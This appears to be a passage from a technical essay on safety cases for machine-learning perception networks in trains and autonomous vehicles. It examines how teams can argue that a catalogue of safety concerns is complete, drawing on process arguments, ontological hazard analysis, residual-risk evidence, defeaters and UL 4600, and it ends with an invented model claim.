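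The delay between an architecture and its entry in a catalogue is hard to measure because companies seldom announce when a design enters commercial use, but publication dates give a rough idea. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* traces the planning-oriented design of current end-to-end networks to a 2023 paper. A year later, the Bosch list mentioned end-to-end driving only as something that needs further work. Field experiments with language models in Talk2Drive appeared in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues' safety argument for such systems followed about two years later, in 2026. Even that paper only analyses two failure modes and doesn't offer a catalogue.

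Users of catalogues add to the delay. Pavlitska and colleagues based their 2026 risk assessment on five entries from 2020.

Some delay is unavoidable, because people have to study a design before they can describe how it fails. ISO says its specification covers the principles of established and well-understood classes of machine learning, and a new architecture takes time to become one of these. In the meantime, teams can check their networks against the conditions that Abrecht and colleagues set out. If a network has a memory, controls its own future inputs or changes every month, the team needs a further analysis before relying on the fourteen concerns.

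## Arguing in a safety case that a catalogue is complete

A team that has treated every concern in its catalogue can conclude that its network is safe enough only if the catalogue omits nothing that matters. This premise is easy to leave unstated.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, give the example of a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The safety case lists three design errors that could lead to wrong entries: a user may press two keys at once, users may read the markings differently, and one press may register twice. It presents evidence against each error and concludes that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. That conclusion relies on an unwritten rule that dealing with all the *identified* errors is enough. A reader can accept all the evidence and still doubt the conclusion, because there may be a fourth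 error.

For a perception network, the argument looks like this:

1. The catalogue contains every concern that matters for this network.
2. The team has reduced each of these concerns to an acceptable level.
3. Therefore, the network is safe enough for its task.

Engineers can produce plenty of evidence for the second statement, such as test scores and label checks, but none of it supports the first. The words "that matters" allow omissions that would almost never cause harm, but the team still needs a reason to think its omissions are of this kind.

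### From a list to evidence

The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, the method that Schnitzer and colleagues tried out on a driverless regional train, is a systematic way to support the second statement. It has four steps:

1. The team starts with published lists, removes concerns that don't apply and adds any others it knows of. Problems with synthetic data, for example, matter only if the project uses synthetic data.
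2. It breaks each concern into goals that are narrow enough to assess.
3. It gives each goal one or more requirements that the evidence either meets or fails.
4. It gathers the evidence, makes improvements where a requirement fails, and repeats this until the evidence meets every requirement.

Some requirements involve no measurement. For poor design choices, for instance, a set number of independent experts might have to approve the developers' reasons.

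The train's track detector is a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The researchers divided the concern "lack of robustness" into three goals for it:

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are not relevant to this use | Specialists in safety, AI and railways approve the reasoning | A written argument |
| The detector withstands the difficult conditions in the ODD | Its score under each condition reaches the threshold for that condition | Tests on altered images |
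| A search has found no unknown weaknesses | Its score on images from the search reaches a threshold | "Counterfactual analysis" |

The first goal covers why adversarial attacks are excluded. The researchers argue that an attack is unlikely and that academics still disagree about whether it's worth testing and hardening networks against attacks.

For the second goal, the detector has to pass separately under each of the six conditions derived from the ODD, so a good result in rain can't make up for a poor one in low light. A suitable score is the number of pixels marked as track in both the label and the network's output, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. If each marks 1,000 pixels and 900 of these are the same, the score is 900 / 1,100, or about 0.82. The threshold for passing depends on how likely and how severe the condition is. Real images of some conditions are scarce,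 so the team alters ordinary ones, for example by changing brightness and contrast. It then has to show that the altered images are realistic enough, which is a separate concern on the list.

The third goal exists because the six conditions may not be the only ones that matter. Schnitzer and colleagues define the aim of the search and the pass mark but don't specify how to search. The score doesn't reflect weaknesses the search missed, and those it found are no longer unknown, so a pass is only as convincing as the search. A team could test its search by planting a weakness. For instance, it could train a copy of the network without any images of leaf-covered tracks and check whether people who don't know this find the problem.

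Schnitzer and colleagues expect teams to extend the list when they discover new concerns. They also warn that a team can lose information when it breaks a concern into goals, so the team has to argue that the goals together cover the whole concern. Completeness therefore comes up several times in one safety case. In the train example, something could be missing from the published lists, the concerns the team kept, the three goals or the six conditions.

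The researchers acknowledge that even treating every concern would not be enough to calculate the train's probability of causing harm. Nobody can work out from a score of 0.82 in fog how often the train will hit something, because that also depends on how often there is fog, where in the image the errors occur and what the other components do. The researchers see their method as one part of a larger safety case.

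The first statement, that the catalogue contains every concern that matters, needs its own argument. Safety engineers have proposed four kinds, based respectively on the process, a model, the residual risk and recorded doubts.

### A competent team used accepted methods

An assessor can inspect how a team looked for concerns, even though nobody can inspect the concerns that nobody has thought of. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, gives the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. To answer the objection that the log may be incomplete, Hawkins argues that qualified people followed a rigorous, clearly defined process that included a thorough review. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, similarly allow a safety argument to use a list of hazards if there is evidence that a competent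 team produced it by accepted practice. They leave the details of the analysis out of the argument, which keeps it short enough to review.

Bennett (2016) defended this standard in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, part of a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Completeness may be hard to prove mathematically, Bennett wrote, but engineers only have to make their best efforts with up-to-date, accepted techniques. A team can meet this standard, and there is evidence that the quality of the process matters. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. Hawkins reports that the review concluded a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

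A good process can still produce an incomplete list. The two English hospital teams used a standard method, but neither listed missed doses. In Hawkins's example, the log did not include allergic reactions to the materials, although people already knew from earlier pumps that these could occur.

"Accepted practice" is also a weaker basis for machine learning than for chemical plants, where engineers have decades of experience with HAZOP. It is weaker still for the most advanced general-purpose AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reported that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that it is currently unclear which hazardous events to identify for such systems.

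Hawkins proposes combining the process argument with a way to report hazards once the pump is in use. The safety case must show that users know about the reporting process and have the tools for it. A team could also try its process on an older system whose failures are known and publish the share of them it found. The share might differ for a new system, but it would be more informative than a list of the team's qualifications.

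### The list covers everything a vocabulary can express

Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, asks two questions of any safety analysis: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, developed a method for answering them, now called ontological hazard analysis:

1. Describe the system so simply that the description is close to obviously correct.
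2. List every object in the description, with its properties and its relations to other objects. These form a vocabulary.
3. Find the accidents and hazardous events that the vocabulary can express, for example with HAZOP guidewords. Then analyse their causes and choose countermeasures.
4. Add a little detail to the description, show that the new version is consistent with the old one, and repeat the analysis.

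The idea of adding detail in small steps came from the verification of a mobile-phone protocol in the 1990s. Ladkin's group began with a simple queue, in which one operation adds items at one end and another removes them from the other. A colleague then connected this queue to the full protocol with about 100 pages of proofs. If every step is correct, people only have to judge whether the queue was the right starting point, which is much easier than checking a whole protocol.

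This approach gives "complete" an exact meaning that an outsider can check. A vocabulary with three objects, two properties and one relation between pairs of objects allows 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15 basic statements. Each can be true or false, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible states. The number is finite, though many of these states would be impossible or harmless. It grows quickly as the vocabulary expands, so analysts need guidewords or another systematic way to search.

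In the 2016 discussion, Ladkin recommended that analysts first find every hazard that meets their stated criterion, then ask what the criterion fails to cover. Ladkin's example was a hazard analysis published by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Daniel Jackson showed by formal analysis that it was incomplete, and Jan Sanders then used ontological hazard analysis to find features that Jackson had missed too. This is some evidence that ontological hazard analysis finds more, but it also shows that one formal analysis can miss what another finds.

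Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, distinguished internal completeness, which means finding everything that follows from the model, from the question of whether some dangers lie outside the analysis or disappear when analysts simplify the system. In Rae's view, analysts can establish internal completeness only if they have a complete causal model of the properties that matter and keep it accurate. Rae's main objection was that the more effort people put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the more likely it is that safety problems lie outside it. Rae also wanted evidence that companies using the method build better systems, not just examples chosen by its supporters. Rae presented the distinction as opinion and experience, without strong evidence.

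Thomas replied that engineers have to satisfy themselves somehow that they understand what they are trying to do. He argued that writing that understanding down formally can then only help, because software tools can point out errors and inconsistencies. Ladkin replied that most people who regularly analyse hazards and want to improve consider relative completeness important, and that a team can demonstrate it objectively to assessors.

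Rae's objection is stronger for a perception network than for a phone protocol. A queue is easy to describe correctly, whereas "detect every pedestrian" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian and how much of one must be visible. And because a network's behaviour emerges from training, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, no series of small, provable steps leads from that requirement to millions of trained parameters. A vocabulary is still useful for the development process, because someone reading a list of cameras, images, labels and labelling staff can notice that the company supplying the images is missing.

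### Unknown causes contribute little risk

A team may be able to show that its list is good enough without showing that it is complete. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown driving scenarios is acceptable, and the same reasoning can apply to unlisted concerns. An injury counts towards the total risk even if nobody can identify its cause, so evidence about the total covers unlisted concerns too. This argument deals more directly with what matters to a passenger than the other three do.

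Adding up the listed risks does not show that a catalogue is complete, because the sum counts every unlisted risk as zero. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, risk is judged as a whole instead of one risk at a time, and that the standard highly recommends summing the risks.

The main objection is the amount of evidence required. Suppose the target is at most one injury per 20 million kilometres, and the team estimates that listed concerns cause one per 50 million. Unlisted concerns could then cause at most one per 33 million. To establish this with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 100 million kilometres without an injury from an unlisted concern, by the same bound used for a team's 300 failures. The team would also have to know the cause of every injury, and the software and driving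 conditions would have to stay much the same throughout. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that a conservative statistical test of an AI system requires an impractically large number of samples.

A manufacturer can respond by starting with a few vehicles in a narrow ODD, using field monitoring to check the original estimate, and expanding as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm an unlisted concern can do in the meantime, although the evidence is still missing at release. Simulation can add kilometres, but only for conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

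### The team has recorded its doubts

Instead of trying to prove that nothing is missing, a team can collect reasons to think that something is. Safety engineers call such reasons defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the conclusion: Tweety is a penguin.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence: Tweety is actually a bat.
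- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but questions what follows from it: Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young.

Their approach uses eliminative induction, in which confidence in a claim grows as people remove reasons to doubt it. They write the result as i|n, where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number removed. This is not a fraction or a probability. For the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, they identify six doubts and remove four, giving 4|6. The two residual doubts are that the test users may have been untypical and that the conditions of use may have been untypical.

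An invented example shows how this could work for the claim that a catalogue omits nothing that matters for a particular pedestrian detector:

| Reason for doubt | Type | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash report describes a perception failure that fits no entry | Rebutting | The team added an entry and tested for the problem | Removed |
| The experts reviewed plans for an older camera | Undermining | They repeated the review with the current plans | Removed |
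| The HAZOP covered every part of a diagram that had no place for labelling | Undercutting | The team added labelling and repeated the analysis | Removed |
| The experts all knew the same earlier catalogue | Undercutting | The team could not find others in time | Remains |
| The company that trained the original network does not disclose its failures | Undercutting | The team asked and was refused access | Remains |

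The result is 3|5, but the two remaining rows are more useful than the score. An assessor can use them to decide where to look, and the manufacturer can use them to decide what else to investigate.

The score is easy to manipulate. A team can get a perfect 1|1 by thinking of one weak objection and refuting it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each doubt. This record matters most for dismissed doubts, because a reviewer may disagree with the dismissal.

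A list of doubts can be incomplete for the same reasons as a list of concerns. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts, and suggest stopping when no further ones are credible. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as a negative argument that refutes every reason why the main claim could be false. An incomplete list of doubts is particularly serious for this kind of argument, because any missing reason goes unrefuted.

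Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, starts with a positive argument and uses defeaters to challenge it. The team must consider reasonable doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. It may not be able to resolve every doubt. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good reason to think this is enough, but a third could still occur. They then estimate its likelihood and consequences, decide whether to accept the risk, and record that decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a safety case is not complete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, and recommends dealing with the most significant defeaters first.

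Deciding which doubts are credible still takes judgement, so it helps to involve people with different views. Hawkins asks developers to challenge their own argument every time they add a level of detail, because reviewers at the end may find problems that are expensive to fix by then. Independent reviewers then look for what the developers overlooked. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) held workshops to identify defeaters, and *CoDefeater* (2024) examined whether language models could suggest new ones.

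### Long lists as prompts

UL 4600 contains long lists of things to consider, but treats them as a starting point. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes it as a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". These include lightning striking a moving vehicle and pieces of black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road. The standard's prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and Koopman says companies only have to act on those that matter for their vehicle.

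In its summary of the current edition, UL (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and it expects design teams to add items relevant to their own vehicle and ODD. Working through all 291 pages therefore does not show that a team has found everything. In the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), UL wrote the prompts for light road vehicles and made no specific attempt to provide extensive lists for other machines. A team building a farm robot could therefore consider every prompt and still miss the robot's main dangers.

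A team that responds to a prompt by excluding something from the ODD has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a journey, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the area for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable.

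The same rule would suit safety concern catalogues. A developer could treat the fourteen Bosch entries as questions, justify each one it sets aside, and add concerns from its own test drives. A team could still stop at the end of the printed list. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as a self-audit, but the assessor may work for the same company. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside organisation, which seems sensible because an outsider has less reason to accept a short list of additions.

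### A model claim

The arguments work best when a claim states exactly what they support. The following claim is for an invented delivery company, with invented figures:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This claim covers version 4 of the network that detects pedestrians in images from our vans' front cameras. The vans drive on city streets at up to 50 km/h, as described in version 7 of our ODD. |
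| Claim | Our list of 19 concerns includes every applicable entry from the three catalogues we name in the appendix. It also includes every concern we found by applying 12 guidewords to all 40 parts of our development and operation diagram. We do not claim that it includes every possible cause of failure. |
| Method | Two teams made separate lists, and a third person merged them and recorded every rejected entry. After fixing the list, we checked it against 300 independent failures from test drives. Each failure fitted a specific entry. |
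| Date | We finished our literature search on 30 September 2026 and fixed the list on 1 November 2026. |
| Known exclusions | We exclude deliberate attacks, for reasons that our security team has approved. Other parts of the safety case cover electronic faults, tracking and planning. |
| Remaining doubts | Both teams had read the same earlier catalogue. We have no access to failures recorded by the company that trained the original network. |
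| Triggers for revision | We will review the list if a failure fits no specific entry, if we change the camera, network design or source of training data, if we extend the ODD, or if a new edition of a named catalogue appears. We will review it by 1 May 2027 in any case. |

The claim is modest enough that an outside assessor can check it by comparing the list with the three catalogues, looking for parts missing from the diagram, and reading the rejected entries. The 300 failures support a numerical bound, but only for failures like those in the test drives. The safety case would still need separate evidence that the residual risk is acceptable.

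A broad entry could prevent the first trigger from ever applying. To avoid this, the company could ask someone outside the team to sort the failures, and accept that a failure matches an entry only if the entry would have led an engineer to test for that problem.

Hawkins recommends similar triggers: evidence against the safety case, changes to the system or its use, and problems that emerge from routine safety management. While a team assesses the effect of such a change, it may have to restrict the system or stop using it. If a van failed to detect a pedestrian and the catalogue had no matching entry, the delivery company might have to keep its vans off certain streets until engineers found the cause.
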